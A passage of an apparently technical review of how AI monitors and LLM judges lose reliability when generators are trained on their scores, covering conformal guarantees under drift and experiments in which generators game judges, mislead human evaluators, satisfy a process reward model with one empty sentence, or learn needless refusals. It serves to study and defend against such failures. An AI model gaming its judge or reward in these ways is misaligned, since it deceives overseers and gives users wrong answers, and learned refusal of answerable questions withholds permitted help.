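*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the same bound but warns that total variation is impractical to estimate without knowing the probabilities that each distribution assigns. A developer who has both versions of a generator can calculate these probabilities for any answer, and so can estimate the KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation:

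TV ≤ √(KL/2).

The error rate among released answers can rise by more than coverage falls. Suppose the system releases half of all answers and 10% of those are wrong, so 5% of all answers are both released and wrong. If the total variation is 0.10, up to 15% of all answers could be released and wrong, or 30% of those released. In general, the limit on the error rate rises by the total variation divided by the share of answers released.

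| KL divergence, in nats | Largest total variation | Coverage, if it was 90% | Errors among released answers, if they were 10% and half are released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | at least 85% | at most 20% |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | at least 80% | at most 30% |
| 0.08 | 0.20 | at least 70% | at most 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | at least 40% | no limit |
| 2 | 1 | no limit | no limit |

These are small amounts of drift. Choosing the better of two answers can already produce a divergence of 0.19 nats, at which this bound allows coverage to fall by up to 31 points. At 2 nats or more, Pinsker's inequality gives no information, since total variation can't exceed 1.

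A monitor may still work when the total variation bound is vacuous. Suppose a generator learns during training to end every answer with the same polite sentence, which it never used before. No complete answer could then appear both before and after training, so the total variation distance is 1. But if the added sentence doesn't change the monitor's scores, the guarantee still holds.

How well a guarantee carries over to new answers depends on how the scores and labels change. In *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), the loss of coverage depends on the total variation between the monitor's errors on the old and new answers, rather than between the raw data. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics with Applications to Bootstrap* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This is enough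 because coverage depends only on whether an error is below a cutoff. In one of the paper's examples, the total variation bound can't guarantee 90% coverage at any setting, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound can. However, measuring the monitor's errors on new answers requires labels, and a developer who has those labels can recalibrate the monitor instead.

The KL divergence between the old and new texts can also miss a change in behavior. It is zero if a coding agent writes "I ran the tests and they all pass" as often as before but runs the tests less often. The bound holds only if the text determines whether the answer is correct, or if the divergence covers the agent's actions as well.

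### Reusing old labels

Labels on an old generator's answers can sometimes yield a guarantee for a new generator. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) weights each old answer by the ratio of its probability under the new generator to its probability under the old one, as Ackermann and colleagues did with human judgements. It also caps this ratio, which keeps the new generator close to the old one, and uses the old data to find the highest cap at which the estimated risk is acceptable. The system enforces the cap by discarding some of the new generator's answers. The method needs a starting generator whose risk is already acceptable.

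In one experiment, researchers repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model with DPO to propose better sequences, some of which were invalid because they broke a constraint. The share of invalid sequences soon rose above 80% when it was not controlled, but the researchers could hold it near a chosen limit. Moderate limits also gave slightly better sequences, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

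The weights become a problem when training changes the generator a lot. In the earlier KL penalty example, the share of answers to a question that were accepted rose from 0.1% to 96%. A sample of 1,000 old answers would contain about one accepted answer, and its label would determine almost the whole estimate. The method would then set a low cap, which limits gaming but also improvement.

### Guarantees at a stable point

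Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study coverage once repeated retraining has reached a performatively stable monitor. They call the response of the answers L-sensitive if, for any two monitors f and g,

TV(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L × (distance between f and g).

The transfer theorem applies the carry-over rule to a retrained monitor. Suppose a developer has retrained a monitor to within a distance of 0.1 of the stable one and calibrated it for 90% coverage on fresh answers written in response to it. If L is 0.5, the total variation between these answers and those written in response to the stable monitor is at most 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the retrained monitor's coverage on the latter is at least 85%.

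The stronger the feedback, the more labels it takes to estimate the stable prediction. If the share of right answers is a + Lθ when the monitor predicts θ, the stable prediction is a/(1 − L). At L = 0.9, an error of one percentage point in estimating a becomes an error of ten points in the stable prediction, and reducing that error tenfold takes a hundred times as many labels. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that the number of labels grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², so L = 0.5 takes 4 times as many as L = 0. Their algorithm for the general case needs even more, in proportion to 1/(1 − L)³.

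If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both coverage and informative sets in every environment. The proof uses two environments and a small number e. The share of right answers is always e above the prediction in the first environment, up to 1 − e, and always e below it in the second, down to e. Retraining ends with nearly all answers right in the first and nearly all wrong in the second. If e is small compared with 1 divided by the number of labels, no method can reliably distinguish them, so the only safe set contains both "right" and "wrong".

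This is a worst-case result, so a particular monitor with L above 1 may still work well. In the earlier tone example with a KL penalty of weight λ, L is 0.36/λ if we measure the distance between two monitors by the largest difference in their scores. With λ = 0.25, L is 1.44, yet retraining settled within a few rounds on a calibrated monitor that could still rank answers to some extent.

Most of the paper's experiments use simulated data. In one set, the number of labels needed to bring coverage within two points of the target was close to 107/(1 − L)² + 97 for L up to 0.7, as the theory predicts. In a test with real credit data and simulated responses, a method calibrated on old data fell well below 90% coverage, while one that was retrained and recalibrated stayed near 90% but had wider intervals. The test doesn't show how much retraining added to recalibration, because it didn't vary them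 separately.

### Does a smooth response give a finite L?

To apply their theory to strategic classification, Mahrous and Di Pietro argue that if each agent's best response changes smoothly with the classifier, then L is the largest rate of that change. This step seems to leave out a condition. Suppose every answer starts with a score of exactly 0.5, and a small change in the monitor leads the generator to raise them all to 0.501. The response is smooth, but the old and new scores don't overlap, so the total variation between their distributions is 1. It stays at 1 however small the change in the monitor is, so no finite L exists.

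The starting scores also have to be spread out smoothly. If they are evenly spread over a range of width 0.1, a shift of 0.001 gives a total variation of 0.01, compared with 0.001 over a range of width 1. L therefore depends on how concentrated the scores are as well as on how fast the generator responds. The paper's lending example accounts for concentration by limiting how many applicants can have nearly the same score, but its section on strategic classification doesn't.

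An L below 1 isn't always enough for retraining to converge either. In most of the simulations, the outcome is normally distributed with variance 1 and mean 0.3 + Lθ, so L there is the slope of the mean. The total variation sensitivity is about 0.4 times that slope. With a slope of 1.2 it is about 0.48, which meets the conditions stated for the paper's parametric algorithm, but each round of retraining multiplies θ's distance from the stable point by 1.2. This can happen because total variation measures how much probability moves and ignores how far it moves. That matters less for a monitor, whose outcomes are only right or wrong, but the distance between predictions still has to be measured in probabilities. If the prediction in the impossibility proof is expressed in percent instead, L drops from 1 to 0.01 and the problem is just as hard.

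### Could a developer estimate L for a generator?

Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest estimating L from pilot deployments. For a generator, each pilot is a training run against a different monitor. If the total variation between two runs is larger than the distance between their monitors, L is above 1. But a smaller total variation doesn't show that L is below 1, because L is the maximum over all pairs of monitors and the developer has tried only a few.

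Limiting how much the reward changes may not limit how much the model's answers change. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that an ideal policy trained only to maximise reward can change abruptly after an arbitrarily small change in the reward. If ten answers tie for the highest score, the policy might choose each of them 10% of the time. A tiny bonus for one of them makes the policy choose it every time, so the total variation distance between the old and new policies is 0.9.

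A KL penalty removes these jumps. If the generator reaches the optimum for a penalty of weight λ, starting from the same original model each time, the earlier formula implies that L is at most 1/(2λ), with distance again measured as the largest difference in score. L therefore stays below 1 when λ is above 0.5, but could be as high as 5 when λ = 0.1. Calculating this limit requires no pilot runs, but the formula no longer applies if training stops early or continues from a previous version, as may happen in practice.

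Rodemann and colleagues measure response more simply, as the share of people in a sample who change their behaviour, such as drivers who take another route. Under this measure, nearly every long answer from a generator would count as changed, because a generator rarely repeats one exactly. A developer could instead count changes in whether answers are right and whether the monitor accepts them, although this again requires labels.

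### Loosening a threshold step by step

In Mahrous and Di Pietro's theory, the answers respond to the monitor but not to the threshold that the developer calculates afterwards. If developers reward a generator for passing a threshold, recalibrating the threshold changes the reward, and the answers may change again. In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat people as responding to the threshold itself.

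The developer starts with a threshold so strict that nothing can go wrong, for example by releasing no answers. In each round, the developer collects labelled answers written under the current threshold and considers looser ones. A looser threshold is acceptable if

(observed risk) + (margin for sampling error) + τ × (change in threshold) ≤ α.

The last term, τ times the change in threshold, allows for the model changing its answers in response to the new threshold. Suppose the limit α is 5%, τ is 1, the current threshold is 0.80 and the margin is 1%. If lowering the threshold to 0.75 would release wrong answers in 2% of cases, the total is 2% + 1% + 5% = 8%, which is above the limit. If lowering it to 0.78 would release them in 1.5% of cases, the total is 1.5% + 1% + 2% = 4.5%, so the developer moves to 0.78 and collects new answers. The process stops when the steps become too small.

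With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the risk stays at or below α at every threshold along the way, and the final threshold isn't needlessly strict. This requires that τ be at least as large as the true sensitivity of the losses to the threshold, and that the risk never rise as the threshold gets stricter. The share of all answers that are both released and wrong meets this second condition, but the error rate among released answers may not, since a stricter threshold can remove more right answers than wrong ones. If the system releases half of its answers, a 5% limit on that share allows a 10% error rate among released answers.

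Li and colleagues tested the method on credit data, with simulated applicants who lowered their predicted risk by up to 0.3 if that got them approved. They used 2,000 labelled cases per round and allowed a risk of 30%. They calculated from the peak density of the scores that the sensitivity was at most 1.38. The method kept the risk under control when τ was above 1.38 and also when it was 0.5, which suggests that the calculated limit was quite cautious. They knew how applicants would respond in this simulation, but with a generator, τ would be a guess, and a new trick that becomes worthwhile between two thresholds could raise the risk by more than τ allows.

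### A guarantee for each training round

The ordinary guarantee for released answers seems the best fit for a monitor that a developer recalibrates after each round of training. The developer freezes the new generator, collects fresh answers through the system that users will have, labels them and chooses a threshold with Dong and Shinnou's bound. The guarantee then covers that version of the generator until training starts again, and it doesn't require an estimate of L or a stable point.

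The main burden is collecting a new set of labels for each round. Guaranteeing many rounds at once makes the error limit only slightly stricter. In the example with 500 accepted answers and ten thresholds, a 95% guarantee for twenty rounds together lowers the error rate allowed in the sample from about 6.5% to about 5.5%.

Performative Risk Control is suitable if the generator keeps adapting to a threshold during use, and the transfer theorem if the developer wants to know the coverage at the eventual stable point. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) provides coverage when people alter their features in response to a model. Mahrous and Di Pietro point out that such prediction sets must allow for the worst plausible response, which can make them very wide. If a generator could give any wrong answer a high score, every set would have to contain both labels.

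Fresh calibration guarantees an error rate only on average over questions. If a fifth of the released answers are to hard questions, an overall error rate of 10% could combine 2% on easy questions with 42% on hard ones. Fresh calibration also can't restore a signal that gaming has removed. In the tone example, once every answer is assertive and 60% are right, no threshold can achieve an error rate of 10%. Dong and Shinnou's method then reports that the target is unattainable, and the system releases no answers.

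## Experiments that train a generator against a fixed monitor

Recalibrating a monitor after a round of training protects users, but a developer also needs to know how much reliability the monitor can lose during the round. To measure this, researchers keep a monitor fixed, train a generator on its score and check the answers against a separate standard. In most of these experiments, the score rose much more than accuracy, though the damage varied a lot in size and kind.

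### Reward models and human evaluators

The best-known early experiment used reward models, which predict preference rather than correctness. Gao and colleagues had a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgement and trained smaller ones, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then optimised a generator against a small model and used the large one to measure the true score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator, the change in the true score was close to

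- d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly overoptimisation reduces them. Under best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

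The generator's size made little difference to overoptimisation. Generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak true scores at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, since it limited how far the generator moved but didn't improve the true score at a given divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so their divergences in nats aren't comparable.

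Human evaluators can lose accuracy in the same way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one generator to answer questions about long passages (the QuALITY dataset) and another to write programs (APPS), using automatic rewards that imitated human evaluation. People then had three minutes to judge an answer with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run.

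Correctness barely changed, but the evaluators' false-positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on QuALITY and from 29.6% to 47.9% on APPS. The paper's abstract reports these increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, which are percentage points. The relative increases are about 59% and 62%.

Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the generator got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the rise. The generator was trained on an automatic reward rather than the evaluators' verdicts, so the effect carried over from that reward to people. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

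### More accepted answers, but no more correct ones

Zhou studied a monitor that judges whether answers are correct. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, and Zhou used DPO to train it on its own verdicts, which it made without reference answers. Zhou prevented the generator from reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy near 20%, although the same model solves about 93% of these problems when it can reason.

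A separate check compared each final number with the answer key. The judge had no access to the key, and training did not use it. The table gives the results on 1,319 test questions after two rounds of training. The first two rows are averages over three runs, and the other two come from the run with the smallest effect.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
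| Wrong answers accepted | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Right answers accepted minus wrong answers accepted | 31.3 points | 5.9 points |

This judge was poor even before the generator's training, when only about 28% of the answers it accepted were right. Afterwards about 21% were, which is hardly better than accepting everything. The newly accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than the earlier ones and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong. They weren't padded with confident phrases.

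As a control, Zhou repeated the training with the answer key supplying the reward. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than one point. This shows that the judge's reward, rather than DPO, caused the inflation. It also shows that such a short run could teach the generator very little maths, so the flat accuracy in the original run isn't surprising.

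With Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge, the generator gamed the judge in three of five runs. Acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in those runs, again with no gain in accuracy. The other two runs showed no inflation, so a developer who tried only one run could easily have concluded that the judge was safe to train on.

### Why the gap can't exceed the error rate

Let a be the generator's accuracy, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts and f the share of wrong answers it accepts. The judge accepts a·t + (1 − a)·f of all answers. Subtracting the accuracy gives

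gap = (1 − a)·f − a·(1 − t).

Since f is at most 1 and the last term can't be negative, the gap is at most 1 − a, the generator's error rate. The error rate is the limit because a judge can overstate accuracy only by accepting wrong answers.

| Zhou's setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, little reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
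| Qwen3-8B, little reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | not reported |

In the settings with high accuracy, gaming could have little effect on the average. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the judge even understated accuracy, because it rejected more right answers than it accepted wrong ones. High accuracy probably also changes what the generator learns, because training it to prefer accepted answers over rejected ones is closer to training on correctness when most accepted answers are right.

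But a small gap doesn't mean the monitor works. With reasoning, the judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The limit also applies to each group of questions separately. A generator that is right 95% of the time overall could be wrong on nearly all of the hardest 5% of questions, and the gap there could be close to 100 points.

### Other judges and ensembles

The wrong answers that fooled the generator's own judge also fooled three judges that were not used in training, including two from other developers. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of the wrong answers before training and 57% after. Gemma-3-12B went from 76% to 92%, and a larger Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, went from 57% to 77%.

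Zhou then combined the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges and accepted an answer only if all three did. This ensemble still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the mildest run and 65% on average over three runs. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, it would have accepted 47% in the mildest run.

Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible and half look clumsy, and each of three judges accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the clumsy ones. A single judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers. If the judges' mistakes were independent, all three would accept only 0.5³ = 12.5% of wrong answers. But because they all favor plausible answers, all three accept (0.9³ + 0.1³)/2 = 36.5%. If training then makes every wrong answer plausible, that share rises to 0.9³ ≈ 73%.

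Zhou proves that other voting rules have the same weakness. If an extra vote for acceptance never counts against an answer, making wrong answers more plausible can't lower the ensemble's false-positive rate. The proof assumes that all the judges respond to a shared signal of plausibility, so it doesn't rule out combining a judge with a monitor that checks something else, an approach that Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of effort supports.

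Using the ensemble as the reward didn't change accuracy, but it raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share of wrong answers accepted by the 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, which wasn't part of the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

### Judges that answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject answers when uncertain didn't help much. On a sample of 128 questions, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When Zhou required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the generator's, it accepted only 1.2%. That is about one of roughly 90 wrong answers, but a larger test gave a similar result. In that test, the judge solved all 1,319 problems without seeing the generator's answers, and accepted only answers that matched its own. It accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers before training and 1.0% after.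 It also accepted 97% of the right ones.

Suppose the judge's own answer doesn't depend on the generator's, and the judge accepts only an exact match. A wrong answer can then pass only if the judge makes the same mistake, so

false-positive rate ≤ P(the judge's own answer is wrong) = 1 − solving accuracy.

The judge's solving accuracy has to be measured on the questions the generator got wrong, which are likely to be harder than average. Zhou's judge solved 93% of them, so if it checked the generator's answers against its own independent solutions, its false-positive rate would be at most 7%. The observed rate was lower because two wrong answers to the same problem seldom match. The earlier rate of 71.9% is far above this limit, so that judge can't have been comparing the generator's answers with independent solutions.

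Zhou also used the solving judge as the reward. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and accuracy stayed roughly flat. In principle, the generator could learn the judge's typical mistakes in a longer run and push the false-positive rate up towards the limit.

Having the judge answer first depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. If it solves only 30% of a set of hard questions, the limit lets it accept up to 70% of the wrong answers, and it rejects right answers that it can't reproduce. Zhou tested this on programming problems by keeping a program that the judge preferred from a set of 16. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, answering first widened the gap between acceptance and correctness from 59 to 64 points. For a judge with 8 billion, it narrowed the gap from 38 to 23 points, and a judge with 14 billion did no better.

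In the maths experiment, the judge could solve 93% of the problems and the generator only 20%, so a user would have been better off with the judge's answers. The method can still be useful when the two models are equally accurate. If each is right 70% of the time, independently, and their answers match one time in ten when both are wrong, the judge accepts about half of the answers, and about 98% of those are right. The results would be worse if the models tended to fail on the same questions.

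Some of the benefit may come from extra computation rather than from having the judge answer first. In the runs with Gemma, the judge that solved the problem itself could write up to 2,048 tokens, while the judge that scored a visible answer could write only 256. The exact-match rule also needs answers that can be matched exactly, such as numbers, and Zhou leaves open-ended answers to future work.

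### How far a stronger judge delays the damage

Zhou's main experiments used one model as both generator and judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, separated the two roles. Wang trained generators with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, using reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Each generator was trained against several frozen judges, for a total of twelve generator–judge pairs. Before training, Wang fitted each judge's yes-or-no output to the observed correctness of the generators' answers, so every judge started out roughly calibrated.

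Wang counted an answer as accepted if it passed a threshold that let through 80% of right answers at the start of training. Acceptance of answers to held-out questions rose in all eleven pairs for which Wang recorded it. Average accuracy, measured on each generator's most probable answer, rose by no more than 4 points in any pair. Results for the smaller generator, which started at 33% accuracy, depended heavily on the judge.

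| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45% → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43% → 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 9% |

Even the best judge went from accepting about one in six wrong answers to accepting nearly half of them. With the weakest judges, the generator also lost most of its ability to solve the problems as a result of training.

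Wang ran a control that rewarded correct answers. The larger generator's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its flat accuracy under the judges was due to the judges' rewards. The smaller generator's accuracy rose by 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9). Since it didn't clearly improve even with perfect rewards, its failure to improve under the judges can't be attributed to the judges' rewards.

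Randomly sampled answers became more accurate. With the Qwen2.5-3B judge, accuracy rose by 13 points for the smaller generator and 23 for the larger one after 50 steps. Wang attributes most of this gain to the generators settling on answers they already favoured. Users who receive sampled answers still benefit, though training on correct labels also produced this gain.

The wrong answers that passed contained ordinary mistakes. One solution added 5, 8 and 28 pictures and got 31 instead of 41, and the Qwen2.5-7B judge scored it 0.82. In a sample of 220 accepted answers, the first error was most often a wrong plan (127 answers), followed by wrong arithmetic (54). A judge that checked the working could have caught many of these errors.

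To compare judges with different starting points, Wang measured how much of the remaining room for false positives the generator had used up:

fooled fraction = (current false-positive rate − starting rate) / (1 − starting rate).

With the smaller generator and the Qwen2.5-3B judge, this fraction reached 0.3 after about 17 steps, at a KL divergence of 5.0 to 7.3 nats. With the larger generator and the Qwen2.5-7B judge, it reached 0.3 after about 45 steps, at 13.5 to 15.8 nats, although Wang recorded the divergence for only two of these four runs.

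These values aren't safe limits for other systems, since 0.62 nats was enough in the tone example. Much of the divergence Wang measured may come from changes to the solutions that were unrelated to fooling the judge.

### Does the gap between generator and judge matter?

Two explanations fit the general pattern. A more accurate judge may be harder to fool regardless of the generator. Or how hard a judge is to fool may depend on how far its ability exceeds the generator's, in which case a judge that works today would fail as generators improve.

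Across the twelve pairs, judges with a higher AUC tended to end up with a lower fooled fraction (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The rank correlation between the gap in ability and the fooled fraction was −0.30 (95% interval −0.80 to 0.34). A direct comparison of two pairs is also evidence against the gap explanation. The smaller generator with the Qwen2.5-3B judge had a larger gap than the larger generator with the Qwen2.5-7B judge, but it fooled its judge sooner and more thoroughly.

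Even so, twelve pairs aren't enough to settle the question. Wang calculated the gap from the judge's AUC and the generator's accuracy, and there were only two generators, so the gap and the AUC move almost together. The interval for the difference between their correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00. The correlations with the speed of fooling didn't clearly favour either explanation. AUC also doesn't fully explain how often judges were fooled, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three developers ended with fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

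Wang barely tested judges clearly weaker than the generator, the case that matters most for oversight. Only one judge was smaller than its generator, and it solved almost as many of the problems (58.5% against 61%). It also came from a different model family. The comparison judge's fooled fraction was already 0.965, so the smaller judge could hardly have done worse.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) covers that case with larger models. A generator comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained against a frozen, weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and quickly learned to game it. With an even weaker judge, the generator learned to do so faster. This fits both explanations, since weakening the judge makes it less accurate and also widens the gap in capability between it and the generator.

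The same experiment also included a version with a critic, a second player that argues against the generator before the judge decides. With debate, the judge stayed reliable throughout training and the generator's peak accuracy was higher. An extra round of debate made up for a weaker judge. The critic gives the judge information that isn't in the answer, so this setup is more than a text-only monitor.

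### Which errors spread to new questions

A judge can make two kinds of mistake, accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones, and training may pass them on to the generator differently. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, examined both in 814 training runs. Generators with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave short factual answers or said "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of acceptance was above one half.

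Training mostly taught generators which wrong answers their judge would accept on particular questions. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the generator trained against it 34 points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points.

When a monitor doubted a whole kind of question, the generator did learn to refuse new questions of that kind. One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. After training, the generator, Llama-3.1-8B, refused to name 98% of such capitals on new questions, although it could name them before. It still got 94% of the refused capitals right when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". With a more lenient grader, changing only the verdicts on those twelve answers raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%.

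A majority vote of five judges didn't remove this blind spot. The judges rejected the same answers, so the vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve, and the two generators refused to give 85% and 95% of the capitals they could name before.

The finding about wrong answers seems to conflict with Zhou's and Wang's, where more wrong answers passed on questions that weren't in the training set. The results probably differ because a worked maths solution has a style of reasoning that a generator can reuse on any problem, whereas a short factual answer has little room for one. Yue and Vance found that habits of form did carry over to new questions. When a grader rewarded long answers, the generator gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Their KL penalty may also have limited how far the generators changed.

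Studies of process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer, show how much the habits a generator learns depend on the monitor. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) trained a small generator on difficult competition problems using rewards from two such models. With Skywork's model, the solutions became elaborate and the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%.

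To find out how much of that reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained generator's solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, training had raised the generator's average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, came from wording. The other 57% isn't evidence of better mathematics, because the generator can also game the monitor by changing a solution's content.

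When the generator was trained against Qwen's process reward model, its reward reached 1.0 while its accuracy fell to zero. It ended up writing a single sentence that promised to solve the problem step by step. The reward was the lowest score of any step, and this sentence contained no error because it made no mathematical claim.

### The trade with refusals

Developers can make a judge stricter so that it rewards fewer wrong answers, but this also leads to more refusals. At the usual cutoff of 0.5, one of Yue and Vance's judges accepted 70% to 80% of the original answers, many of them wrong, and the generators trained against it learned to answer nearly every question. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions after training with this judge, compared with 11 after training on the answer key.

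Yue and Vance then raised the cutoffs until each judge accepted as many answers as the key did. With two of the four judges tested this way, Llama gave about a third as many wrong answers, and its overall reward, recomputed with the correct answers, hardly changed. But it also refused to name 42% and 38% of the former-state capitals it had known. With the other two judges, it refused only 3% and 7%. At an even stricter cutoff, it refused to name about nine in ten with all four judges.

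This damage didn't show up in the usual summary figures. Generators trained with strict judges refused to give 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, about the same as the 26.6 for generators trained with equally strict random rejections. But training with judges concentrated the refusals in particular subjects, so a developer would have to count refusals separately for each kind of question to notice.

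A small change to a judge's instructions can have as large an effect as changing the cutoff. In Zhou's programming experiment, Llama-3.1-8B judged the same candidate programs under a strict instruction and a lenient one. It understated the quality of the selected programs by 11 points under the strict instruction and overstated it by 72 points under the lenient one.

A generator may stop giving answers if its reward doesn't depend on giving one. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a generator on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, almost entirely because the share of responses in the required format fell from 90.0% to 10.9%.

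When the trained generator did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training. But the 65.7% is based on only about 35 answers, and in a smaller test the generator was right on one out of five. Sahoo and Shenk also couldn't tell whether it had learned to avoid answering. The reward favoured responses longer than the length limit, and the limit cut off the final line, where the answer belonged.

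### Imperfect rewards that still helped

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) damaged a perfect reward in several ways and compared the results. The generator had to explain an access-control policy's decision to allow or block a request by naming the factors behind it. A program could work out exactly which factors mattered, so the researchers knew the true quality of every explanation. True quality started at 0.731.

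| Reward used in training | True quality after training |
|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Checks only whether the named factors are enough to settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Checks only whether the decision is right | 0.714 |
| Random errors on 5% of factors | 0.821 |
| Random errors on 15% of factors | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Uses an outdated policy with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
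| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.865 |

When the reward depended only on whether the named factors were sufficient, the generator gamed it by listing more and more irrelevant factors, which carried no penalty. In the first of the two runs, the quality score from the reward was 0.940, but the true quality was 0.667. Checking only the decision failed because nearly every explanation already had the right decision and earned full marks, so 137 of the 150 training steps had no differences in reward to learn from.

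The outdated policy gave scores more than 30 points too low by the end of training, yet training on it worked about as well as training on the exact reward. For each question, the algorithm subtracts the average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. If the correct scores for three answers are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and a badly calibrated monitor gives them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, both sets become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the generator learns the same thing from either. A monitor whose scores are too inaccurate to show users can therefore still be a good reward, provided it keeps ranking answers correctly as they change.

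The language-model judge also improved the generator, but its task was much easier than a text-only monitor's because it only identified which factors the explanation named. The program still determined which of them mattered. The result comes from a single run.

Yue and Vance found another imperfect reward that worked. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the original generator and treated the most common answer as correct if at least 20 agreed. If fewer agreed, only "I don't know" earned a reward. On average, the results were within 0.2 points out of 100 of those from the real answer key, and the generators refused only 9% and 11% of the capitals they had known. The researchers fixed these substitute keys before training, so the generator couldn't raise its reward with more convincing wording.

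The method worked less well when the generator was overconfident. For one generator on one dataset, 29 of the 32 samples had to agree before an answer was right even half the time. With the cutoff at 20, the method rewarded many wrong answers, and the result was 3.4 points below the answer key. Raising the cutoff to 27 removed the difference, but choosing that cutoff requires a sample of labelled answers.

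The amount of damage is harder to predict than its direction. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the sufficiency experiment with other software, models and settings, true quality was lower than with the exact reward in all ten comparisons. It fell short by between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. One model lost almost no quality at first, but after more preparatory training made it better at the task, the same reward lowered its quality by 0.09.

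## Ageing, retraining and auditing a monitor as the generator improves

A monitor can also become less reliable when developers update or replace the generator without using the monitor's score. This is ageing, as distinct from gaming. In ageing, no training step favours the monitor's mistakes, so nothing specifically pushes wrong answers towards high scores, though they can still receive them.

### How a monitor ages without anyone gaming it

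Suppose a generator writes 100 answers, of which 60 are right, 30 contain an arithmetic slip and 10 misread the question. The monitor accepts 90% of right answers, 10% of those with slips and 60% of those that misread the question. Then a newer generator corrects 25 of the slips.

| | Older generator | Newer generator |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 85 |
| Wrong answers: slips | 30 | 5 |
| Wrong answers: misreadings | 10 | 10 |
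| Wrong answers accepted, on average | 9 of 40 (23%) | 6.5 of 15 (43%) |
| AUC of the accept-or-reject decision | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy among accepted answers | 86% | 92% |

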